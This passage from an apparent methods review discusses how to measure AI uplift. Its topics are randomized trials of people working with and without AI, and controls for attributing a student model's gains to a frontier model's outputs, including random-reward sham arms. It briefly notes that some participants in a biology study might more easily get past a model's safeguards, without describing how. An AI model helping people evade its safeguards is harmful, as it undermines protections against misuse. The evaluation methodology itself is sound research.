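The speedup is probably still real. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it worked by itself after a person started it, so enthusiasm could have done little to speed those sessions up. Any bias would have to come mostly from people working slowly in the sessions without the agent. The three-hour limit also made the measured speedup smaller, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached it and none of the sessions with the agent did. For example, a task that would have taken five hours by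 hand was counted as three. The figure of 2.11 is less certain than the direction of the effect, because it comes from only five people, all with master's degrees in data science.

High expectations don't always improve results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was available. The programmers recorded their own times, so their optimism would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. Asking them whether AI helped would have given the wrong answer, as it did with the Turkish pupils.

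### People who refuse to work without AI

METR's trial is also the best-documented case of a control condition that people later became unwilling to accept. The programmers were regular contributors to large open-source software projects, with an average of five years' experience on the project they worked on. Each of them listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues then decided at random, task by task, whether to allow AI. They measured

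$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1,$$

so a positive $S$ means that AI slowed people down.

The study fixed its list of tasks before random assignment, which prevented a common error. In studies that count lines of code or completed tasks, AI can raise the count without anyone getting more done, because it writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

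METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more programmers:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first trial |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | Returning programmers: −18% (−38% to +9%); new programmers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The second set of results suggests that AI had begun to save time, but METR calls it "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

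Random assignment can't correct for this, because people choose which tasks to submit before the assignment. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours unaided. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the programmer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it. The trial will measure a saving of about 8%, which is correct for those six tasks but much too low for the programmer's work as a whole.

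Other tasks were assigned but never finished. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks. If people abandon the slow tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, which again hides some of the benefit of AI. Time measurements had also become less reliable, because programmers often did something else while they waited for an AI agent to finish.

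METR thinks its second estimate is probably a lower bound on the time AI saved. This seems right, since both kinds of missing task make AI look less useful. But METR had also cut the pay by two-thirds, which probably drove some people away, and nobody can separate the effect of the pay cut from that of the growing reluctance to work without AI. The results therefore don't show how much the tools improved between the two trials. Even for the ten programmers who returned, the two trials' confidence intervals overlap.

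METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. More people might accept the control condition if trials were shorter and better paid, but each hour would cost more. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from withholding tasks, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each programmer to work either always or never with AI would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks. However, people who dislike working without AI for a few days may refuse to do so for several weeks, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

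Trials with novices have had less trouble so far. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who would not accept random assignment, so the people most attached to AI may be missing from their sample too. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and these were split reassuringly evenly, with 12 from the control group and 13 from the AI arm. The main analysis kept every participant in the arm they started in. As more students come to rely on chatbots for coursework, it may become hard to recruit novices who will spend eight weeks without one.

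### Unequal skill and changing models

A trial can also go wrong because people in the AI arm don't know how to use AI. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. In a small trial, most of the more skilled users may also end up in one arm by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by grouping people by experience and then assigning them at random within each group.

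Training helps, but it should come before people are assigned to an arm, so that both arms receive it. Hong and colleagues did this with a four-hour course on language models, which covered writing prompts, giving a model images and documents, and dealing with invented answers. If only the AI arm had taken the course, the trial would have measured the combined effect of the models and four hours of teaching. Even with this training, some people in the AI arm exchanged almost no text with the models over the whole trial, while others exchanged as much as 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

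In METR's first trial, 93% of the programmers had used tools like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used when AI was available. METR gave them a Cursor subscription and basic training but didn't require them to use it. Still, for some programmers the trial compared work in an unfamiliar editor with work in one they had used for years, which may account for part of the slowdown.

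Zhang and colleagues' participants may have had the opposite advantage. All were novices in biology, but some had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them. People with that background would probably gain more from a model than other novices, and might also find it easier to get past its safeguards. This could have affected the study's finding that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

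The right group to test depends on the question. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts distinguished between how well people use AI for a task today and how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of practice. Most trials measure the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second. Training participants for longer, or recruiting people who already use AI every day, would bring a trial closer to measuring what practised users could do.

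The models may change during a trial. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI arm got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. The comparison was still fair, because everyone in the arm got the new models at the same time and the control group worked over the same period. But it measured the effect of a changing set of models, and tasks finished early couldn't benefit from the later ones.

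A change to the AI models during a study does more damage if it reaches only some participants. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, so people who did their tasks early never had it. The effect was probably small, because only 11% of participants used it and the team found no significant difference in the results. Unannounced changes, like the rise in refusals that one of Paskov and colleagues' experts noticed, are worse, because they can lower the measured uplift without the researchers knowing why.

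The usual remedy is to use one version of the model for the whole study, as both Kelly et al. and Paskov et al. recommend. For a closed model, this requires the developer's cooperation. Researchers without it can ask the model the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers.

### Testing each person with and without AI

METR's trials, the reproducibility study and part of Zhang and colleagues' study had each person work both with and without AI, so differences in talent between groups could not distort the results.

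The saving in participants can be very large. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of people's scores and $\rho$ the correlation between a person's scores on two tasks. With $n$ people in each of two separate groups, the variance of the measured difference is $2\sigma^2/n$. If $n$ people each do one task with AI and one without, it is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

With a correlation of 0.7, 15 people who work under both conditions give as precise a result as two groups of 50.

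The reproducibility study also controlled for task difficulty. At least one person attempted each paper with the agent and at least one other attempted it without, so a hard paper could not lower the results of only one condition. This matching is a large part of why the study could get a clear result from so few people.

The main danger is carry-over, where working under one condition changes how a person performs under the next. Suppose AI raises scores by 20 points, and practice on a first task raises everyone's score on the second by 5. Suppose also that people who use AI on the first task learn something from it that is worth another 8 points when they go on to work without it. Measured from the score of someone who does a first task unaided, the results are:

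| Order | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 20 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 7 |
| AI second | 20 + 5 = 25 | 0 | 25 |

If half of the participants follow each order, the average difference is 16 points. The practice effect cancels out, but half of the carry-over remains, so the measured uplift is 4 points too low. Randomizing the order of conditions, as Nadgir and colleagues did, therefore solves only part of the problem.

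Carry-over can also exaggerate uplift. People who get used to AI may become worse at working without it, or just less patient. One programmer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If the 8 points in the example were a loss instead of a gain, the measured uplift would be 24 points.

Researchers can check for carry-over by looking only at each person's first task, before anything can carry over. If the order was random, this is an ordinary comparison between two groups. It is much less precise than the full result, but a large disagreement between the two would be a warning. Long breaks between tasks may reduce impatience, but they won't make people forget what they have learned. This design therefore suits short, separate questions better than laboratory work, where someone who has learned to keep cells alive with a model's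 help can't become a novice again for the control condition.

When the same people work both with and without AI, some of the other failures also become more likely. A person who used a chatbot in the morning but isn't allowed to use it in the afternoon still has access to it. Participants can also see what the researchers are comparing, so their expectations are more likely to affect the result. METR's programmers could hold back particular tasks only because they knew that each one might have to be done without AI.

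## How can a trained model's gain be traced to the frontier model's outputs?

Researchers can train identical copies of a student model on different texts, but they still have to decide which texts to compare with the frontier model's.

In distillation, researchers usually send a list of questions to the teacher model and save its answers. Then they fine-tune the student model, adjusting its weights in small steps to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to each question. Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, did this at Microsoft with the largest Llama 3.1 model as the teacher and two smaller Llama models as students. They used only the text of the teacher's answers, not its internal probabilities, so the same method would work with a closed frontier model.

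Models often score higher after training on a frontier model's outputs, but this doesn't show that they have acquired the frontier model's knowledge. Suppose a small model scores 40 out of 100 on a bookkeeping exam, and 60 after training on a frontier model's answers to bookkeeping questions. The answers may have taught it some rules of bookkeeping. They may also have taught it to put the final figure where the marking program reads it, or to write out more working before answering. Perhaps any text about bookkeeping, or any further training at all, would have had the same effect.

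### The set of controls

Researchers can separate these possibilities by training other copies of the student on other text and keeping everything else as similar as they can. Suppose the frontier model itself scores 80 on the exam, and the copies of the student score as follows:

| Training data | Exam score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 40 |
| The student's own answers | 44 |
| A bookkeeping textbook | 46 |
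| The same textbook, rewritten as questions and answers | 50 |
| An open-source model's answers | 54 |
| The frontier model's answers | 60 |

The untrained student's score is the starting point for every comparison, and researchers often get it wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers that claimed to improve language models' reasoning through further training. Most of them reported much lower scores for the untrained model than its developer or a standardised evaluation did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. The usual causes were problems such as an unsuitable prompt, a limit that cut answers short, or a marking program that failed to find the answer in the text. Researchers should therefore test the untrained student with clear instructions and a few examples of the required format before they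 train a copy of it.

For the own-output control, the student answers the training questions itself, and researchers train a copy of it on those answers. No stronger model is involved, so any gain must come from the procedure. A model can gain from its own text because the training answers are often written under different conditions from those of the test. Shirgaonkar and colleagues gave the teacher elaborate prompts, some of which asked for step-by-step reasoning, and trained the students to respond to a short, plain prompt. They cite earlier work that used one model as both teacher and student in this way. If a model works carefully only when a long prompt tells it to, training on those careful answers can teach it to work carefully without that prompt. In the bookkeeping example, the own-output copy gains 4 points, so some of the 20-point rise could have happened without a teacher.

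Researchers often check a teacher's answers against an answer key and discard the wrong ones. If they filter the student's own answers the same way, the key adds outside knowledge, because the copy of the student trains only on answers known to be correct. The own-output arm then measures the combined effect of the training procedure and the key. It is still the right comparison if the frontier arm also used the key. Training a second copy on the student's unfiltered answers would show how much the key contributed.

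To test whether the teacher had to be a frontier model, researchers can have an open-source model answer the same questions under the same instructions, then train another copy of the student on its answers. In the example, this copy scores 54, 6 points below the copy trained on the frontier model's answers. Researchers should use the best open-source model they can get for the subject, since a weak one would make the frontier model look more necessary than it is.

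In the textbook control, a copy of the student trains on chapters of prose. The chapters contain facts and worked examples but give little practice in answering exam questions, so the copy may fail to use what it has learned. The frontier model's 14-point advantage over the textbook therefore reflects both content and format. Rewriting the same chapters as questions and answers helps separate the two. In the example, the rewriting raises the copy's score by 4 points, and the student trained on the frontier model's answers still scores 10 points higher.

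If the frontier model rewrites the textbook, its outputs enter the control. A person, the student model, or an open-source model told to add nothing that isn't in the book could do the rewriting instead. It is easy to let a model's outputs in without noticing. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, built one of their training sets from organic chemistry textbooks. A language model extracted the questions, and DeepSeek's R1 wrote all the answers. That suited their goal of finding the best training data, but the set would have been useless as a textbook control, because the student was trained to produce R1's answers.

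The last control keeps the frontier model as the teacher but changes the topic of its answers. Researchers might train a copy of the student on the frontier model's answers about gardening and then test it on bookkeeping. If it improves nearly as much as the copy trained on bookkeeping answers, most of the gain came from general habits, such as checking a result or laying out the steps.

Guha and colleagues show how large such an effect can be. They trained a small open-source model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on R1's answers to different sets of questions and then tested it on mathematics, coding and science. The scores they list give the student an average of about 29.3% on the science tests before this training. R1's answers to physics questions raised this to 43.2%, and its answers to organic chemistry questions raised it to 45.3%. Its answers to either of the two best sets of coding questions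 raised it to 40.7%, which is roughly 70% to 80% of the gain from science answers. This is probably because the student learned from R1 to write long chains of reasoning, which help with almost any hard question.

The choice of unrelated subject can also distort the comparison. If training on it damages the student, the relevant data looks better than it is. The worst set of coding questions left the student at 24.7% on science, below where it started, and the physics answers lowered its coding average from about 17% to 12%. The relevant data looks worse than it is if the unrelated subject shares skills with the exam. Cookery would be a poor control for a bookkeeping exam, for example, if many of the answers scale recipes up and down, because that also trains arithmetic. Using two or three unrelated subjects and reporting them all would be safer.

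| Arms compared | What the difference estimates | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers and untrained student | Effect of the training procedure | A bad prompt for the untrained student |
| Open-source model's answers and own answers | Effect of an outside model | Longer or better-checked answers from the outside model |
| Frontier and open-source models' answers | Effect of using a frontier model in particular | A weak open-source model, or different questions |
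| Rewritten textbook and original text | Effect of the question-and-answer form | Facts added or lost in the rewriting |
| Frontier model's answers and rewritten textbook | Advantage over published teaching material | A book that omits topics on the exam |
| Frontier model's answers on the subject and on another | Effect of material about the subject | Skills that both subjects share |

### Matching the data

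These comparisons work only if the arms are alike in everything except the difference under study. That includes the training questions, which can have a large effect on the result. Guha and colleagues kept the student, the teacher (R1) and the number of examples (31,600) the same and changed only the source of the coding questions. The student's average over eight tests ranged from 21.6% to 38.8%. The untrained student averaged about 31%, so training on R1's answers to the worst set of questions lowered its score. If a frontier model wrote its own questions while an open-source model answered questions from a web forum, researchers could credit the frontier model's answers with a gain that came from its questions.

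Researchers can isolate the effect of the answers by giving every model the same questions. But writing good questions may be part of what a frontier model contributes, and fixed questions would hide that contribution. Separating the two effects requires an extra arm in which the open-source model answers the frontier model's questions. If a model trained on the frontier model's questions and answers still outperforms one trained on this arm's data, the difference comes from the answers.

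The amount of training text is hard to match when the two models' answers differ in length. If the frontier model's answers average 600 tokens and the student's average 200, then with 10,000 questions each, the frontier arm trains on 6 million tokens and the own-output arm on 2 million. Researchers could equalize the totals by collecting three different answers to each question from the student, but the own-output arm would then have three times as many examples. This is still a reasonable solution, because Guha and colleagues found that collecting many answers to fewer questions worked about as well as collecting one answer to each of many questions. Cutting the frontier model's answers to 200 tokens would be a poor solution because it would remove the ends of the answers, which contain the results.

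A better approach is to ask every model for answers of about the same length, as long as none of them has to pad or leave out steps. This matters because answer length is associated with success. When Guha and colleagues selected mathematics questions by the length of another model's answers, the student's mathematics average rose to 66.0%, from 58.8% for the same source without the selection. This shows that two datasets with very different answer lengths are unlikely to be equivalent in other ways. It doesn't prove that length itself helps, because long answers also tend to go with hard questions.

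If length is part of the frontier model's advantage, matching output lengths removes a real benefit. A comparison with natural lengths shows what somebody would get by collecting the frontier model's outputs as they come, while one with matched lengths shows whether those outputs are better for the same amount of text. At test time, every copy of the model should have the same output limit, set high enough that none is cut off.

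The prompts must match too. If the frontier model receives an elaborate prompt and the open-source model receives a single plain line, part of the difference comes from the prompt. Answer format can also affect the scores. A model trained on answers that always end with the result on a separate line will lose fewer points to a careless grading program than one trained on prose. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving every copy a few examples of the expected format during the test and by manually checking a sample of the answers marked wrong.

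Tuning effort is the easiest thing to get wrong by accident. Fine-tuning requires choices such as how many times to go through the data and how large each adjustment should be. The best settings for short answers may be poor for textbook chapters, so using the same settings for every arm can be unfair. Trying more settings for the arm the team favours can also be unfair. Suppose a team tries ten settings for the frontier arm and one for each control, and that scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even if the settings make no difference, the best of ten results will be about 3 points above the average, which is half of the frontier model's 6-point lead over the open-source model in the bookkeeping example. Each arm should get the same number of attempts. The team should use a separate set of practice questions to choose the best attempt for each arm, and use the real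 exam only after the choice is final.

### The gap recovered

Points on an exam are hard to compare between studies, so researchers may report the gap recovered instead:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{frontier model} - \text{untrained student}}$$

For the copy with the frontier model's answers, this is $(60 - 40)/(80 - 40)$, or 50%. The other copies gained less:

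| Training data | Points gained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 4 | 10% |
| Textbook text | 6 | 15% |
| Rewritten textbook | 10 | 25% |
| Open-source model's answers | 14 | 35% |
| Frontier model's answers | 20 | 50% |

The measure comes from OpenAI researchers who were studying almost the reverse situation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained strong models on answers from weak ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out their "performance gap recovered" as

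$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

Here "weak" is the weak teacher's score, "weak-to-strong" is the strong student's score after training on the weak teacher's answers, and "strong ceiling" is the same student's score after training on correct answers. When GPT-4 was the student and the teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much older model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks.

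When the formula is used for distillation, the teacher's score becomes the top reference point instead of the bottom one, and the untrained student's score becomes the bottom. Burns and colleagues knew that their student could reach the ceiling because it had done so when trained on correct answers, but a small model may be unable to match a frontier model whatever it trains on. If it recovers 50% of the gap, the other half could be due to poor training data or to the student being too small.

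Another arm would help distinguish these. Suppose professional bookkeepers write and check a set of answers, and a copy trained on them scores 65. If this is close to the best the student can do, training on the frontier model's outputs gained 20 of a possible 25 points. Reporting only the 50% figure would make those outputs look much less effective.

The share can also exceed 100%. On some datasets, the student models in Shirgaonkar and colleagues' study matched or beat their teacher's score. The teacher had written the training data with the help of an elaborate prompt but was tested with no examples to follow, so its score was a low estimate of what it could do. For a fair top score, the frontier model should be tested under the conditions in which it wrote the answers.

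The shares in the table overlap, so they can't be read as separate contributions, such as 10% from the procedure and 15% from the textbook's facts. Every trained copy went through the training procedure, so its effect is present in all five rows, and the rows add up to 135%. Taking the first row and then the increase at each later row gives 10, 5, 10, 10 and 15, which add up to 50%. Any list of numbers that ends at 50 would give the same total, so it is no evidence that the pieces are separate causes. The second piece, for example, comes from comparing the student's own answers with textbook prose, which changes both the content and the form.

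Even when a study varies one thing at a time, the size of a piece can depend on the order. Suppose the team adds another arm, in which a copy trains on bookkeeping notes that the student itself wrote as continuous prose, and this copy scores 43:

| | Prose | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own knowledge | 43 | 44 |
| Textbook's knowledge | 46 | 50 |

The textbook's knowledge adds 3 points in prose and 6 points as questions and answers. Practice with questions adds 1 point when the student already knows the material and 4 points when the material is new. Together, knowledge and form add 7 points, but there is no single correct way to divide that total between them, because each makes the other more useful. A study can instead report the effect of a particular swap. Replacing the open-source model's answers with the frontier model's, with everything else the same, raised the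 share of the gap recovered from 35% to 50%.

A small gap makes the result sensitive to noise. Suppose that on an easier exam the untrained student scores 76, the trained one 78 and the frontier model 80. The gap recovered is again 50%, although training added only 2 points. If a few lucky or unlucky guesses shift the untrained student's score by one point, the result changes to 33% or 60%. On the original exam, the same error would change it only to 49% or 51%. When the untrained student and the frontier model score nearly the same, the gap between them may be mostly noise, and the share recovered becomes meaningless.

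Shares are also hard to compare between studies whose gaps differ in size. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, on an image recognition test, the share as Burns and colleagues define it was high when the weak teacher scored close to the strong student's ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened. Some of this is expected, because a better teacher should produce a better student. Recovering 60% of a narrow gap may therefore be a smaller achievement than recovering 30% of a wide one, so reports should give the gain in points as well as the share.

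The problem that Chandak and colleagues found is worse for this measure than for a simple difference, because the untrained score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If a proper prompt would have raised the untrained student's score from 40 to 48 without changing the trained copies' scores, the frontier model's answers would have recovered 12 of 32 points, or 37.5%. The own-output copy and the copy trained with textbook prose would both have scored below the untrained student.

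### Training on random rewards

In medicine, a sham treatment shows how much patients improve from a procedure that omits the treatment's active part. The best-known sham result for language models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead assigned rewards at random, regardless of whether the answers were correct.

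They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-source model that specialises in mathematics, and tested it on 500 problems called MATH-500. It solved 49.4% before training. The gains depended surprisingly little on what they rewarded:

| Answers rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
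| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. A study that compared the trained model only with the untrained one would have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to the correct answers. The random-reward arm closely resembles the own-output control, because the model trained only on text it had written, which was rewarded at random.

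In their February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues kept the figures for random and correct rewards and added that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their tests support this. Most of the Llama and OLMo models they tried gained little from the sham rewards or got worse. On problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

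Training with random rewards apparently strengthened a useful habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often writes its working as code, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code.

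Changing the prompt could produce much of the same gain. When the researchers made the model begin each answer by saying it would use the programming language Python, its score rose by 15.0 points with no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, describes a meaningless prompt that improved on the standard one by 19.4%, apparently in percentage points. That is nearly as large as the effect of random rewards, which shows why the untrained model's prompt matters so much.

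Shao and colleagues traced the strengthening of habits to a safety limit in the training method, which discourages any single update from changing the probability of a piece of text by more than a set proportion, for example 20%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a numerical example in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. If a token has a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit can apply. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both can apply. Rewards assigned by coin toss push probabilities up and down equally often, but for text that the model already favours, the limits restrain only the downward changes.

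Wu and colleagues accept that this happens but think it mainly brings back memorised answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model did so for any problem in a newer set. The test questions had evidently leaked into Qwen's training data. Researchers also call this contamination, but it is a separate problem from people in a control group secretly using AI. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it already reached without the chat template, the standard formatting that developers add around a question.

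Wu and colleagues generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best. They concluded that leaked questions were the main cause of the original result.

Other researchers dispute both explanations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the limit's direct effect is too small to guide learning, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen. They suggest that a strong model does well with random rewards because most of its answers are already right, so fewer mistakes get rewarded. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards didn't reliably help and attributed the reported gains partly to faults in the testing.

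In the newest study, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards could raise scores on newly generated problems, which makes leaked questions unlikely to explain every case. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. Because 68.5% is the best run's score, it shows how large the gain can be but gives little indication of the typical gain.

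Another of their experiments resembles distillation. They took two versions of OLMo 2 from slightly different stages of its original training. The earlier one scored 2.5% on the test and the later one 13.5%. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned rewards to the answers at random. They then trained both versions on both sets, 16 times each.

| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
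|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Within each row, the two versions trained on the same text with the same rewards, so the difference must come from the student. A result for one student may therefore be a poor guide to another, and every arm of a study needs to start from the same weights. Individual runs varied enormously. In one, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0% by training on answers from the earlier version, which could hardly do the task. A team that had done only this run, with no sham arm, might have concluded that the earlier version was an excellent teacher.

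*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls it an open question why random rewards improve a model's results, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and limits. Researchers can use a sham arm without answering that question. Random rewards may strengthen a habit the model already has, help it recall something it memorized, or correct the format of its answers. In each case, the gain doesn't come from knowing which answers are correct, so a study shouldn't credit it to the answer key. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such arms "as diagnostic controls".

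The result doesn't carry over directly to distillation, where the student copies fixed answers without receiving rewards, because fine-tuning may strengthen habits more or less than rewards do. The nearest equivalent is an own-output control that keeps a random selection of the student's answers, without using an answer key. Researchers could also train a copy of the student on the frontier model's bookkeeping answers, shuffled so that each follows the wrong question. Shuffling preserves the vocabulary, length and layout of the frontier model's text but removes most of its value as an explanation. If the shuffled copy improved as much as the copy trained on matching answers, the student had probably learned the appearance of a good answer. Poor performance by the shuffled copy would be weaker evidence, because training a model to answer the wrong question may itself do harm.

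Each of these arms needs several runs with different random seeds, and the study should report the average and the spread. Shuffled answers and the model's own outputs are inexpensive to produce once the questions exist, so training is the main expense.

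## Do frontier outputs teach models more than textbooks or open-source data?

Student models tend to learn more from a frontier model's answers than from ordinary prose, but often no more than from an open-source model's answers. In several recent experiments, students learned less from the model with the best test scores than from a weaker one. These experiments trained students on harmless material, mostly mathematics, programming and questions about documents.

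### Early experiments

Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open-source models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the resulting models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models barely improved unless the training data closely covered the task. They imitated ChatGPT's confident style but gained little of its ability. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

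Later work has weakened this conclusion. ChatGPT in 2023 mostly gave short answers, while newer teachers write out long chains of reasoning that a student can learn to produce. Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples, with reasoning from the open-source model QwQ-32B, and its average over twelve tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%, far more than a change of style. But the model's score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, many of which need specialist knowledge. A student can apparently learn to reason from its teacher's text without gaining facts that the text doesn't contain.

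Gunasekar and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on selected code from the web and about a billion tokens of programming textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The model solved about half the problems in a standard coding test, more than many much larger models. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on published textbooks instead, so the result can't show whether GPT-3.5's text taught the model more than human-written textbooks would have.

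*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal et al., 2024) compared training data from the 27-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. It gave both models the same computing budget instead of the same number of answers, so the smaller model could write about three answers for every one from the larger. Students trained on the smaller model's answers generally learned more mathematics, even though more of those answers reached the right result through faulty reasoning.

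A weak teacher can solve more training problems than a strong one for the same money if it gets more attempts, but it may not if the problems are much harder. Suppose the strong teacher solves 90% of the problems in one attempt and the weak one solves 60%. With three independent attempts for the same money, the weak teacher solves $1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$ of them at least once. On much harder problems, the strong teacher might solve 40% and the weak one 2%, so three attempts would bring the weak teacher only to about 6%. This assumes that someone can tell which attempts are right, as they often can in mathematics and programming.

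### Textbooks and text written like them

Later research supports Gunasekar and colleagues' idea that teaching material makes good training data, but casts doubt on whether a strong model needs to write it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models rewrote existing text in various styles, and other models trained on the results. Formats designed for teaching worked better than simple paraphrases. For most rewriting instructions, though, using a rewriting model with more than a billion parameters made almost no difference. This makes sense for rewriting, because the source already contains the facts. The models trained on the rewritten text still needed ordinary web text to keep their common sense and variety of language.

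*It's All Training* (2026) reports a control closer to textbooks. The researchers trained three identical models of 600 million parameters from scratch, one on synthetic text, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The Wikipedia and PDF models each trained on roughly 155 billion tokens, which took about 17 passes through Wikipedia's 9 billion or so tokens and about 1.2 passes through the PDFs' 130 billion.

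Neither model could give valid multiple-choice answers at first. After the researchers trained both further on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions, the model trained on synthetic text still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. They conclude that format alone does not explain the lead.

This is probably right, but the extra training only partly matched the format. It added about 0.2% to the computing used, whereas the synthetic text had taught the other model to follow instructions and answer formats throughout its training. The Wikipedia and PDF models still did no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but they may have absorbed facts that they couldn't use in an answer. The result therefore supports the claim that small models learn little from raw prose more than it supports the claim that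 educational texts lack the necessary knowledge.

Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that open-source models gained much more from a frontier model's outputs than from textbooks or their own outputs.

### Stronger models that taught less

Guha and colleagues tested three open-source teachers on the same coding questions. Each wrote answers for a training set of 31,600 examples, with the same sampling settings, and the student was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

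| Teacher | Coding | Mathematics | Science | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29.5% | 58.7% | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2% | 54.7% | 46.5% | 42.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.5% | 52.1% | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| None (untrained student) | 17.3% | 46.3% | 29.3% | 31.2% |

R1 was the stronger model on average, beating QwQ-32B by 9 points on one of the coding tests and by 8 and 23 points on the two science tests. Yet QwQ-32B was the better teacher, both overall and when the training questions were mathematical. This result is more convincing because the team had used R1's answers to choose its questions in earlier stages of the project, which should have favoured R1 if anything.

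Training on Phi-4's answers reduced the student's coding score almost to zero. The student is unlikely to have forgotten how to program while improving at mathematics, so it more likely learned to answer in a format the tests couldn't accept. Comparing only Phi-4 and QwQ-32B would have shown a 29-point difference in coding scores, but not that either teacher knew more about coding.

In a separate test with mathematics questions, filtering for correct answers did not improve the student's scores. The team had a GPT model check the answers and kept only those that passed. The student averaged 61.4% in mathematics, compared with 64.8% when the team kept the same number of answers at random.

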